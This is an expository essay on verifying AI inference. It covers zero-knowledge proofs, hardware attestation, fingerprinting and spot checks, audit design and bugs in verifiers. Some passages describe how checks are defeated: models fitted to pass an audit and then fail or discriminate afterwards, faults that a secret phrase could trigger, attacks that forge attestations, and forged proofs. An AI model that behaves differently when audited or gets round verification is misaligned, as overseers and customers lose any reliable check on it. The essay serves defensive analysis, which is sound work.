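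Earlier systems were much slower. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the proof system zkGPT on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On a machine with 192 processor cores, zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to make a proof for 64 tokens, about 1,560 times the 94.55 milliseconds GPT-2 could generate them in. FlashProve's multiple is around twenty times lower, for a far larger model, but the comparison is rough because FlashProve runs on a graphics chip and zkGPT does not.

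Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads because the threads spent their time waiting for data from memory. Their own system, zkComposer, splits the model into groups of layers and proves each group separately. The prover makes a single commitment to the values at each boundary and uses it in both proofs, so it can't use one set of values as the output of one group and a different set as the input of the next. The proofs can run in parallel, which made proving GPT-2 up to 4.83 times as fast. Splitting the text as well as the layers made it up to 6.84 times as fast.

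The only earlier proof for Maverick itself came from an open-source system called VerInf. It took 14.3 hours to prove a pass over 1,000 tokens on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer made by Nvidia. The proof filled 93.6 GB and took another 17.7 hours to check, which is too slow for checking answers in practice, however cheap the hardware. The technology is changing so quickly that figures go out of date within months. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) described zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, but the figure came from work done in 2024. Other groups are also working on proofs for complete language models, including Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*.

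Few customers would pay 72 times as much to verify every reply, but checking a random sample may be enough. FlashProve makes its proofs after the provider has answered, so a customer could wait for the replies and then demand proofs for a random 1 per cent of them. The proofs would take about as much GPU time as the first pass over all the requests. If a provider swaps the model for 5 per cent of 10,000 replies and the customer demands 100 proofs, the chance that none of them concerns a swapped reply is about 0.6 per cent. This works only if the provider can't predict which replies will be checked and the customer treats a missing proof as evidence of cheating. Sampling also gives much weaker assurance about any single reply, so a customer with an important question should ask for a proof of that reply.

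Proving an answer after sending it delays any warning to the customer. A batch of 24 proofs takes nearly four minutes, and by then the customer may have run malicious code that an attacker slipped into the reply. If the reply leaked secret information, no proof can undo the leak. Delay matters less for detecting routine cheating, because a provider who expects to be caught next week has nearly as much reason to be honest as one who expects to be caught immediately.

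For now, the provider also has to cooperate, and none has promised to. Сизов reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy FlashProve. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). A customer today would therefore probably have to choose among cheaper checks.

### Hardware attestation

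A customer could instead rely on a chip to report which software it is running. The usual method begins when the machine starts up. Before each program hands over to the next, it calculates a hash of the next program and sends it to a protected register. The register can't simply be overwritten. It combines each new hash with its existing contents:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next program)

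Here H is a hash function. The final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. If malicious software runs at the third step, it can add more hashes, but it can't find any that return the register to the expected value. Recording programs this way is called measurement.

To check the machine, a customer sends it a fresh random number. The security chip signs the number together with the register's value, using a private key that should never leave the chip. The random number prevents the operator from reusing a report made before it changed the software. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The customer checks the signatures on the report and the certificate, then compares the register's value with the one the approved software should produce.

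Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, published with the security firm Pattern Labs in June 2025, describes a design of this kind. Its central component, a small program called the loader, decrypts incoming prompts and model weights, passes them to the AI chip, and encrypts the results before returning them. The rest of the server never handles the decrypted data, so engineers can change most of the software without putting the data at risk. When the machine starts, a security chip measures the loader and its settings. A separate computer, the keyserver, checks a signed report of these measurements and releases the decryption keys only if the loader is the approved one. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires several engineers to have reviewed the code.

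This design protects secrets, but it doesn't show a customer which model gave an answer. For that, the loader would also need to hash the weights as it loaded them, include the hash in the signed report, and sign every reply with a key that exists only inside the protected environment. This adds little work compared with a zkSNARK, because the chip runs the model as usual and only the hashing and signing are new. In February 2026, the American company Tinfoil announced Modelwrap, which combines protected hardware with a commitment to the weights.

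The customer must trust more people in exchange. The manufacturer has to design the chip properly and protect its signing keys, and someone has to decide which measurements are acceptable. In Anthropic's design the keyserver does this, though the company says it is exploring versions in which outside parties would validate the code and run their own keyservers. Google's similar system, Private AI Compute, gives machines their credentials only if their attestation matches "internal reference values", according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. In other words, Google checks its machines against its own list. This protects users against an intruder who alters a server, but users who doubt Google itself learn little from it unless they can inspect the list and the code behind it.

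Physical access is a greater weakness. Since 2025, university researchers have published several attacks on the protected environments of Intel and AMD server processors, including Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In both, the attacker places a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it stores there, but it always encrypts the same data at the same address the same way, so an attacker can recognise repeated values or put old ones back. TEE.fail used these patterns to recover the secret keys that sign attestations. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for TEE.fail.

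Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to prevent physical attacks, and that customers should rely on the security of the data centre. This is a fair answer for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and worries about hackers or other tenants. It is less useful to a customer who suspects the provider of swapping models, because the provider may own the data centre. Anthropic's design has the same gap. The company says it will rely on its computing suppliers for physical security until AI chips can share encrypted memory with the rest of the server.

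Attestation is therefore most convincing when the provider rents its hardware from a company that gains nothing from the swap. But a dishonest provider could still buy a processor, extract its signing key, and use the key to put valid signatures on reports about a machine that has no protection. To rule this out, the customer would have to know that the chip that signed the report is in the data centre, which the signature alone doesn't show.

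### Fingerprints and spot checks

A third approach is for someone else to run the model again and compare results. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares them using locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar fingerprints for similar data. With an ordinary hash, the rounding differences between two chips would change the fingerprint completely. If one chip calculates 0.71, 3.02 and −1.25 and another gets 0.71, 3.03 and −1.25, their locality-sensitive fingerprints should match closely. A different model might produce 2.40, −0.16 and 0.88, and its fingerprint would be very different.

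With *TOPLOC*, the provider records fingerprints of the model's internal values while it writes the reply. A checker with the same weights runs the model over the finished text and compares its internal values with the fingerprints. Because the text already exists, the checker can process it all in one pass, which takes much less computing time than writing it. In the researchers' own tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the provider and the checker used different types of chip.

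Such a record is encouraging, but it doesn't prove soundness. A method that makes no errors in 1,000 trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.3 per cent, assuming future cases resemble the trials. A provider with money at stake would look for cases that differ, such as a cheaper model trained to imitate the original's internal values. FlashProve is designed for 128-bit security, so forging a proof with the best known attack should take something like 2¹²⁸ steps.

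The checker also needs the weights. This is no obstacle for public models, and *TOPLOC* expects other providers to do the checking. A customer without the hardware then has to trust that the checker ran the model and reported the result honestly. Only the developer or an auditor with access to the weights could check a closed model's answers, so the customer may still depend on the same company.

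*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids a complete second run of the model. The provider commits to the full trace of the computation, and the verifier asks it to reveal entries along a few randomly chosen paths through the model. The commitment is a Merkle tree, a structure of nested hashes that lets the provider reveal one entry and show that it belongs to the trace without revealing the others. In tests on Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, the method avoided the minutes of work that a full proof would have taken.

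Spot checks are well suited to catching a provider who swaps in a cheaper model to save money, because almost every value that model computes will be inconsistent with the committed weights. To pass most of the checks, the provider would have to do most of the original calculation, which would save it very little. If it skipped just 10 per cent of the entries, 50 independent checks would all miss the gap only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Spot checks are poorly suited to catching sabotage. An attacker who wants to change one word of a reply can run the correct model and falsify only a few values near the end, and spot checks are nearly useless against a single false entry among a billion.

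Pal and colleagues build low-overhead checks from methods that let a provider run a model on a prompt it can't read. Hiding the prompt also helps with testing, because a dishonest provider can't tell which questions come from an auditor. *VeriLLM* (2025) proposes another check that needs little computation, for networks where many independent operators serve the same model. Competition among operators gives customers of these networks some protection, though one person may secretly run several of the operators.

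### What one customer has to trust

A translation agency might choose Llama 4 Maverick after testing it on old contracts, then pay a routing service for access to it. After sending the service a new contract, the agency would want to know whether Maverick translated it. The table applies when the routing service runs the model on rented servers and any proof covers the whole reply.

| Does the agency have to trust… | With no check | With attestation | With a zkSNARK |
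|---|---|---|---|
| the routing service to run the model it promised? | Yes | No, provided it cannot tamper with the chip or obtain a signing key | No |
| whoever has physical access to the servers? | Yes | Yes | No |
| the chip maker's design and signing keys? | No | Yes | No |
| the people who wrote and reviewed the code that runs the model? | Yes | Yes | No |
| the people who wrote the checking software? | No | Yes | Yes |
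| the mathematics behind the check? | No | Yes, for signatures and hashes | Yes, for hashes and the proof system |
| whoever says that the measurement or commitment belongs to Maverick? | No, but only because it has the routing service's word and nothing else | Yes | Yes |
| the routing service to keep the contract confidential? | Yes | Less, if the design also encrypts prompts | Yes |

With a zkSNARK, the agency no longer has to trust the routing service, the owner of the servers or the chip maker about whether the committed weights produced the translation. Even if all three were dishonest, a false claim would fail the check unless they could exploit a flaw in the proof system, the verifier program or the agency's own computer. The agency now depends heavily on the people who wrote the verifier, but they don't earn anything when a routing service swaps Maverick for a cheaper model.

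The agency still has to find out whether the commitment is to Maverick. Meta has published Maverick's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can compute a commitment from them and compare it with the published one, as long as whoever made the published commitment also discloses any random numbers used. A customer of a closed model would have to trust someone else's claim about which model the commitment is to.

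## Who writes the statement that is proved

A translation agency that checks a proof learns which model translated its contract, but it probably cares more about whether the translation is right. Premise 3 of the replacement thesis is that people can write the claims that matter as provable statements. To defend this premise, someone has to turn "this model translates contracts well" into a provable statement.

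Someone first replaces what the agency wants with a specification, such as "the model correctly translates at least 95 per cent of the sentences in these test contracts". Someone then writes a program that calculates the score, and the proof covers only what that program did.

Suppose a test contract has 20 sentences, and the model translates 18 correctly and omits the other two. It should score 90 per cent and fail. But if the program divides the number of correct translations by the number of sentences translated, instead of the number in the contract, the model scores 100 per cent and passes. Even without this bug, the program could mislead the agency, because the specification gives every sentence the same weight. A model that dropped "not" from the liability clause would get 19 sentences out of 20 right and pass. Both proofs would be valid, because the program did calculate those scores.

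### A valid proof of an impossible circuit

Researchers at Google and several other institutions estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) that a future quantum computer could work out a Bitcoin owner's private key in about nine minutes. The attack repeats a calculation called elliptic-curve point addition, and the researchers designed quantum circuits that do it with fewer computing resources. They kept the circuits secret and published zero-knowledge proofs of their resource requirements, so that others could check the result without getting what Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* calls a "roadmap for bad actors".

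A quantum circuit is a list of simple operations on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Readers wanted to know whether working circuits of the stated size existed. The specification limited the number of operations, qubits and Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and it is hard to build, so the number of these gates is a common measure of how long an attack would take.

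Google's checking program read a secret circuit, simulated it on 9,024 random inputs, and stopped with an error if any output was wrong. It also counted the operations, qubits and Toffoli gates. Google ran the program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can produce a proof about a run of an ordinary program. The proof showed that Google had an input to the checking program for which it ran to the end and reported counts within the limits.

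Random testing can miss rare differences between the program and its specification. A circuit that was wrong on 1 input in 100 would almost certainly fail, but one that was wrong on 1 in 10,000 would pass about 41 per cent of the time. Such rare errors have little effect on the attack, which can tolerate them.

In April 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found two gaps that mattered much more. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how its researcher Keegan Ryan made a proof that appeared to beat both of Google's circuits on every measure.

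| Reported in the proof | Google's circuit with fewer gates | Google's circuit with fewer qubits | Ryan's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

The program did not check that every instruction in the circuit was valid. A valid instruction had a code from 0 to 17 for its type, which the program used first to add to the right counter and then to carry out the operation. Ryan found that certain codes outside this range made the processor skip the counter but still carry out the operation. The program reported 0 Toffoli gates for his circuit, which used 5,980,691.

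The program also failed to check that the three qubits in a Toffoli gate were different. The gate replaces the value c with c XOR (a AND b), where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If a, b and c are all the same qubit, the result is always 0. Quantum gates have to be reversible, and this operation isn't, because nobody can tell from the 0 whether the qubit held 0 or 1 before. Ryan used the missing check to build his circuit from ordinary, irreversible logic. The circuit added points correctly, but no quantum computer could have run it.

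The virtual machine correctly proved the execution of a flawed program, as *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* points out. The statement Ryan proved was strictly true, since he had an input for which Google's program reported 0 Toffoli gates. It was false only as a claim about a quantum circuit, which is how everyone would have read it.

Anyone who knew the field would have been suspicious of a count of zero, but Ryan could have made the program report almost any number. If a forger had claimed 1.9 million Toffoli gates, a modest improvement on Google's figure, probably no one would have suspected the proof.

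Google patched the program, and its scientific claim was unaffected. Two months after the original paper, André Schrottenloher, of the French research institute Inria, provided better evidence for the claim by publishing circuits that need similar resources, which anyone can inspect. According to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), one of them needs 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, explains that the key ideas were already in earlier papers by his team at Google, and concludes, "We should just publish openly." Readers of an open circuit don't have to depend on somebody else's checking program, but a company that wants to keep its model's weights secret can't follow Gidney's advice.

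Ryan suspects that the developers turned off some safety checks to reduce the computation needed for the proof, since every step of a program adds to it and some checks would have run millions of times. Developers of proofs about AI face the same pressure. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs "redistribute trust" from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers, proof systems and cryptographers. In this case, readers also still depended on Google, which wrote the checking program and produced the proof.

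### A certified model that fails on new cases

In AI, the specification is often a bigger problem than the program. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that a provider run a committed model on a test, prove that each answer came from the committed weights, and publish the proofs with the score. A user who later doubted an answer could demand a proof that the same weights had produced it. At the time, this was practical only for small models. The language model they tested had about 250,000 parameters, less than a millionth as many as Llama 4 Maverick, and one proof took about 46 minutes.

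Proof systems have become much faster since then, but South and colleagues also admitted that such a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and faster proofs cannot remove that limit.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines protocols in which an auditor uses zero-knowledge proofs to check a secret model's accuracy or fairness, and shows that such proofs can be of little use. Its main example is an insurer that uses a model to decide claims and saves money by denying them. The auditor wants to know whether the model will judge future claims accurately, but the proof covers only its answers on the test claims. An insurer that sees the test before committing to a model can build one that handles those claims correctly and denies nearly all others.

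An insurer can mislead an audit even when the cryptography works perfectly. It commits to one model, proves true things about it, and keeps using it after the audit. Also proving that it followed the correct training procedure would not help, because the insurer can follow that procedure on made-up data.

Luck and colleagues tested such attacks on six public data sets on subjects such as employment, credit and crime. The audit set usually contained 1,000 examples, and they held back 30 per cent of the data to represent cases a model would meet after the audit. In one attack, the model scored above 99 per cent on the audit set and below 30 per cent on fresh examples. Tossing a coin would have scored about 50 per cent on these yes-or-no predictions. The researchers also trained models that treated men and women almost equally during the audit and almost as unequally as possible afterwards.

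The attacks worked even when the provider knew only part of the audit set, and standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data regularly missed the manipulation. Most of the evidence comes from decision trees, which classify a case by applying a series of simple rules. The results for neural networks are preliminary, so it is unclear how large a gap someone could create in a large language model.

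Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes. Three were vulnerable, and another three would be if the auditor used public test data, as their designers suggested. The remaining three avoid the problem. One makes the provider commit to its model before seeing the test, and two check fairness on customers' actual queries.

One of the vulnerable schemes depends on the provider committing to its real training data. If the provider does so, the proof supports the conclusion the scheme's designers intended. But an auditor who can trust the provider to be honest about its data has less need for a proof.

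### Choosing the test after the model

The repair that Luck and colleagues propose puts the audit in a different order:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh test examples at random and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves that the committed model passes on those examples.

The provider can no longer fit the model to the test, just as a prover in Freivalds' test cannot fit a false product to a random vector that it has not seen. The auditor can then treat each answer as a fair sample of the model's behaviour, and an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 shows how many are needed. Let p be the true error rate of a fixed model, and let q be the error rate that the auditor measures on n independent examples. For any margin δ,

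P(|q − p| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

To measure accuracy to within 2 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence, the auditor sets δ = 0.02 and requires the right-hand side to be at most 0.01. This means e^(−0.0008n) ≤ 0.005, so n must be at least ln(200)/0.0008, or about 6,600 examples.

The formula does not include the size of the model, so the same number of examples is enough for a small decision tree and a model with 400 billion parameters. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many examples, about 26,500, while raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent takes only about 9,500.

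Suppose the auditor wants a model to make errors on no more than 5 per cent of claims. A model that meets this standard may do slightly worse on a particular sample, so Luck and colleagues would allow a margin δ, here 2 percentage points, and pass any model with a measured error rate of up to 7 per cent. With 6,600 examples, a model with a true error rate of 5 per cent or less then passes at least 99 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate above 9 per cent passes at most 1 per cent of the time. A model with a true rate between 5 and 9 per cent may pass or fail, so the certificate should guarantee only an error rate of no more than 9 per cent. An auditor who needs to guarantee 5 per cent could lower the cutoff to 3 per cent, but this would reject many models that are good enough.

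The amount of computation is manageable. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 6,600 short answers in about 17 hours, and checking the proofs one after another would take about 31 hours. Collecting thousands of new examples with reliable correct answers may well be harder. The auditor can normally use them only once, because the provider sees them during the audit.

The auditor also has to limit the number of attempts, because the bound applies to a single model. If a provider submitted 100 bad models for separate audits and each had a 1 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 63 per cent.

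All these figures assume that the auditor draws examples independently from the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on. No proof can establish that this assumption holds. An insurer's claims may change after a flood, or when it starts selling to a new group of customers, and a sample of last year's claims would then be a poor guide. The assumption is even harder to justify for a chatbot, because nobody knows in advance what people will ask, and people change their questions in response to the answers.

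Even a sample from the right distribution can miss rare failures. If a fault affects 1 case in 100,000, a sample of 6,600 has only about a 6 per cent chance of including an affected case. An insurer may be able to accept that and correct the occasional mistake on appeal. But if an attacker can trigger the fault at will, perhaps by typing a secret phrase, its rarity in ordinary use does not protect against the attack.

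*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that doesn't need new test data. Nobody can directly certify how a model will perform on unknown data, so the researchers instead certify how much its errors on the training data grow when someone makes a series of small changes to its parameters. Models whose errors grow less tend to do better on new cases. For one image-recognition network, they could prove this measurement in about 89 minutes, compared with an estimated 13.5 years to prove every step of its training.

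This saves a great deal of computing, but the agency or insurer would get a proof of something that only correlates with what it wanted to know. Tan and colleagues also assume that the provider has not forged its training data, whereas the insurer in Luck and colleagues' example forges its own.

### Whether "fair", "safe" and "honest" can be specified

Accuracy is easy to define once someone has supplied the correct answers, but fairness has several exact definitions, and they conflict. Auditors often use demographic parity, which requires a model to approve the same share of each group. Another definition, equalized odds, requires a loan model to approve people who would repay at the same rate in every group, and to approve people who would not repay at the same rate in every group.

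Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. A model that approves exactly those 100 people satisfies equalized odds, but approves 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. To satisfy demographic parity by approving 50 of each, the lender has to turn away at least 10 men who would repay and approve at least 10 women who would not.

A better model cannot avoid the conflict. Equalized odds requires the model to approve the same share of repayers, a, in both groups, and the same share of non-repayers, b. The model then approves a share of 0.6a + 0.4b of the men and 0.4a + 0.6b of the women. These shares are equal only if a = b, which means that repayers and non-repayers are equally likely to get a loan.

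A lender could prove that its model satisfies either definition on a given set of applications. The proof would not show which definition the model ought to satisfy, and that choice matters to people who would get a loan under only one of them.

Safety is harder to specify because it depends on what people do with an answer. A nurse and a suicidal teenager might ask the same question about a dose of paracetamol, and a program that receives only the text cannot distinguish them. A developer could instead specify that a second model, acting as a judge, marks at most 1 per cent of the answers to certain prompts as harmful. The developer could also commit to the judge's weights and prove that they produced each verdict. But the result would depend on who chose the prompts and who labelled the examples of harm used to train the judge.

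Some parts of safety have exact specifications. A bank might require that its chatbot reveal an account number only to the account's owner, and software could compare every reply with the bank's records. A single failure would prove that the chatbot was unsafe in this respect, but the check would provide no evidence about whether the chatbot gives ruinous financial advice, even if every reply passed.

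A person is honest when they say what they believe, even if it is false, so comparing a model's answers with an answer key measures accuracy rather than honesty. To specify honesty, someone would need a way to tell from a model's internal numerical values what the model believes, if a model can be said to believe anything. Researchers can train small classifiers, called probes, to predict from those values whether a sentence is true. A developer could then prove that its model's answers agree with a probe, but researchers don't yet know whether the probe detects anything like a belief.

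Premise 3 is therefore false for safety as a whole and, at least for now, for honesty. It holds for fairness only where the people concerned have agreed on a definition. It holds for accuracy if someone can supply correct answers and a realistic sample of cases.

### Why an exact statement may still be better than a promise

A defender of verification could accept all this and still argue that a proved statement is better than most promises. Nobody can disprove a lender's claim that it takes fairness seriously. But if the lender proves that its approval rates for men and women differed by less than 2 percentage points on 6,600 recent applications, critics know exactly what it has claimed and can object to its definition of fairness or its choice of applications.

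Trail of Bits' forgery is good evidence for this reply. Ryan found the gaps in Google's program less than three weeks after the paper appeared, and says this was possible only because Google had published a well-documented simulator and instructions for generating proofs. Google then fixed the gaps. Luck and colleagues could compare nine schemes because the designers had published how they worked, and showed that changing the order of the audit is enough to fix some of the vulnerable ones. An ordinary assurance that a company had tested its model would have given these critics very little to examine.

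However, someone with the necessary skill has to look. Google's paper concerned a threat to Bitcoin and attracted worldwide attention, but a competent critic might never examine a regional lender's fairness certificate. Important parts of even a prominent system can go unexamined. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* mentions a flaw in the proofs behind the cryptocurrency Zcash that nobody reported for about four years.

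Critics also need to see more than the final score. South and colleagues describe a choice between publishing a proof for every answer on a test and publishing one proof of the overall result. The second option stops rivals from using the answers to train a copy of the model, but it stops outsiders from looking for problems that the test's designers did not consider. Suppose that a face-recognition system correctly identifies 891 of 900 light-skinned people and 60 of 100 dark-skinned people. A proof that it is 95 per cent accurate would be valid, but nobody could learn from it that the system misidentifies two in five of the dark-skinned people.

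Most customers would not read the specification. They would see a badge with the words "certified fair", which is as vague as the lender's announcement but looks much more authoritative. People often discount what a company says about itself, but they may be less careful about a claim that comes with a mathematical proof. The defender's reply is therefore strong only for experts who examine the statement.

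The danger is greatest when the provider writes the statement, because it can choose a definition and a test that suit its model. A regulator could prevent this by publishing the specification and the checking program in advance, and drawing the test examples only after the provider has committed to its model. The provider would then have little influence over what it had to prove, but customers would still depend on the regulator's judgement about what to test.

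## Errors in verifiers and in their assumptions

Even if a regulator writes an excellent specification, all that most customers will see is a verifier's verdict, perhaps a green tick on a screen. Premise 4 of the replacement thesis is that the checking itself needs no trust. But the tick can be relied on only if several things underneath it work:

- Some mathematical problems, such as finding two inputs with the same hash, must be too hard for anyone to solve.
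- The hash function must produce challenges that a prover cannot exploit.
- If the proof system needs public parameters made from a secret, the people who made them must have done so correctly, and at least one must have destroyed their share of the secret.
- The equations that represent the program must rule out every incorrect run.
- One compiler turns the program into equations and another turns the verifier's source code into machine code. Both must translate faithfully.
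- The verifier's code must carry out every check in the mathematical description of the proof system.
- Whoever installs the verifier must give it the right parameters, and the software around it must use its verdict properly.

### What auditors have found

In *SoK*, Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) collected 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use SNARKs, a family of short proofs that includes zkSNARKs. Their sources were 107 security audits, 16 public disclosures and the bug trackers of popular projects, covering 2018 to 2024.

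| Part of the system | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| The equations, which developers call the circuit | 99 |
| The compiler that produces the equations | 6 |
| The proof system's own software, including the verifier | 23 |
| The application around the proof system | 13 |

Of the 141 vulnerabilities, 124 broke soundness, so a prover could have used them to get a false claim accepted. Another 14 broke completeness, meaning that the verifier could reject true claims, and three leaked secrets. Soundness flaws survive long enough for auditors to find them partly because ordinary testing misses them. Honest users submit only true claims, so they soon notice and complain when a verifier rejects those claims, but they never discover that it accepts false ones.

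The figures partly reflect where people looked. Audits supplied 86 of the 99 circuit flaws but none of the six compiler flaws, so compilers may contain many more that no one has reported. The figures also don't measure how likely a finished system is to have a serious flaw. But 75 of the 107 audits reported at least one problem specific to SNARKs, so such problems are common in the code that auditors receive.

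### A missing equation

An under-constrained circuit lacks an equation that it needs, and 95 of the 99 circuit flaws were of this kind. Suppose a program should output y = 1 if a model made no mistakes on a test, and y = 0 if it made any. Let x be the number of mistakes. Two equations are enough, with the help of an extra value h that the prover supplies:

y = 1 − x·h

x·y = 0

If the model made no mistakes, the first equation makes y equal to 1. If it made five, the second equation forces y to be 0, and the prover can satisfy the first by setting h to 1/5. If the developer leaves out the second equation, a dishonest prover can set h to 0, which makes y equal to 1, and obtain a valid proof that a model with five mistakes made none.

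Testing the program would probably not reveal the omission. The developer's own prover always sets h to 1/x when there are mistakes, so it produces the right output with or without the second equation. To find the flaw, someone has to ask what other values a dishonest prover could supply.

Chaliasos and colleagues attribute 34 of the circuit flaws to mistakes in translating a program's logic into equations. In another 25, developers failed to restrict an input, sometimes because they expected another part of the system to do it. A mistake can be as small as one wrong symbol. In Circom, a language for writing circuits, the symbol <== gives a variable a value and also adds an equation that forces the prover to use that value. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes a library where someone typed = instead, which left out the equation. Until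 the error was discovered in 2019, a thief could have used it to empty Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from.

The Zcash flaw that went unreported for about four years was also a missing equation. Zcash uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide who is paying whom, and how much. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) traces the flaw to Orchard, one of Zcash's systems for private payments, which launched in May 2022. The circuit lacked a copy constraint, an equation that requires two places in a calculation to hold the same value (GitHub Advisory Database, *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46*, 2026). A prover could therefore use a false value in a multiplication and still pass the check, as if someone who had to prove they had calculated 3 × 4 could calculate 3 × 5 instead.

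The security company BlockSec points out that several audits failed to detect the flaw. Taylor Hornby found it on 29 May 2026 with the help of Opus 4.8, an AI model Anthropic had released the day before. He then wrote a program that created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. Developers fixed the flaw on the real network within four days.

Nobody can tell from the cryptography alone whether someone had already used the flaw, because the proofs hide the evidence. Wilcox and colleagues think prior use is unlikely, since so few people could have found the flaw. But they write that "we do not believe that users should rely on our assessment", and propose moving all the coins into a new system while counting those that leave the old one. If more coins came out than had gone in, some would be counterfeit.

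A similar flaw in a system for proving AI answers would be harder to investigate afterwards. A forged proof about secret weights would look like a genuine one, and there would be no total to check for discrepancies. An auditor with access to the weights would have to rerun old requests and compare the new answers with the originals, assuming that somebody had kept the requests and answers.

### A ceremony that nobody finished

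When Chaliasos and colleagues wrote, they knew of no publicly disclosed attack by criminals on a SNARK system. In February 2026, a thief emptied Veil, a service similar to Tornado Cash, in what zkSecurity calls the first known malicious exploit of a live zero-knowledge protocol. The mistake that made the theft possible then turned up in Foom, a lottery that held far more money.

Both services used Groth16, a popular proof system that needs public parameters made from secret random numbers, including α, β and δ. The participants in a setup ceremony create these parameters and publish the secret numbers only in encoded form, as points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add the encoded numbers, and can use an operation called a pairing to check an equation that multiplies them, but nobody should be able to recover the numbers themselves.

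The proof consists of three more disguised numbers, a, b and c. The verifier calculates a disguised number x from the claim that the prover is making. In terms of the numbers underneath, it then checks that

a·b = α·β + x + c·δ

An honest prover uses the witness to find values that satisfy the equation. A forger could instead use the published points for α and β as a and b, so that a·b cancels α·β. That leaves x + c·δ = 0, so c would have to be −x/δ. Producing that point should be infeasible for anyone who doesn't know δ.

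The software that Veil and Foom used, snarkjs, sets δ to 1 as a placeholder. In the last phase of the ceremony, each participant is supposed to multiply δ by a secret random number, but nobody did this for these two services. With δ equal to 1, the forger only needs c = −x, which anyone can calculate. For example, if α = 3, β = 5 and x = 7, the verifier checks that 3 × 5 = 3 × 5 + 7 − 7. This works for every x, so the verifier accepts any claim.

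A thief withdrew 0.1 ether from Veil 29 times, about $5,000 in total, without having deposited anything. At Foom, security researchers removed the money before a thief could. zkSecurity puts the amount at about $1.4 million to $1.5 million, while Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* (2026) reports $2.26 million.

The mistake was in neither the circuit nor the proof system, so reading their source code would not have revealed it. Foom had been running a public challenge to break its system since June 2025, but the reward of about $500,000 did not bring quick results. zkSecurity admits that the same thing could have happened to a project it had audited, because clients often don't show auditors how they will install the software. Systems that need no secret parameters, such as FlashProve, avoid this failure, but someone still has to install the verifier and give it the right commitment.

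### Checks that the verifier leaves out

Sometimes the equations and parameters are correct but the verifier fails to check something. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk’s PLONK* (2026) describes a verifier for the cryptocurrency Dusk that used four values from the prover's proof in its final equation without first checking them against trusted commitments. A dishonest prover could choose those values to make the equation hold for any false statement, and so create unlimited coins.

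Zero-knowledge virtual machines, like the one Google used for its quantum circuits, have had similar problems. In October 2026 the developers of one, SP1, fixed a flaw in its verifier. A proof could misstate the dimensions of a table of numbers it contained, and the verifier might then accept an invalid computation (EconoTimes, *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs*, 2026). The flaw affected only certain kinds of proof that users passed directly to one version of the verifier.

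*AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that an AI auditing tool found a critical flaw in another virtual machine, OpenVM. The flaw was in an add-on library, so it affected only programs that used that library. If a customer asked whether OpenVM was secure, either "yes" or "no" would therefore be wrong for some programs.

The software around a verifier can also fail. In November 2026, a thief used a forged proof to take between $779,000 and $786,000 from zkLink Nova's bridge, which moves money between blockchains. Fernandez (2026), in *zkLink Nova, una prueba forjada vacía su puente en Ethereum*, attributes the loss to how the system kept its accounts and says the cryptography did not fail.

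Nearly all these cases come from cryptocurrency, where a flaw can be worth millions of dollars to a thief. The money also attracts researchers who look for flaws and report them. A verifier for AI models might tempt fewer thieves, but it would probably get less scrutiny, and a provider that wanted to cheat could study it for years.

### Assumptions that turn out to be wrong

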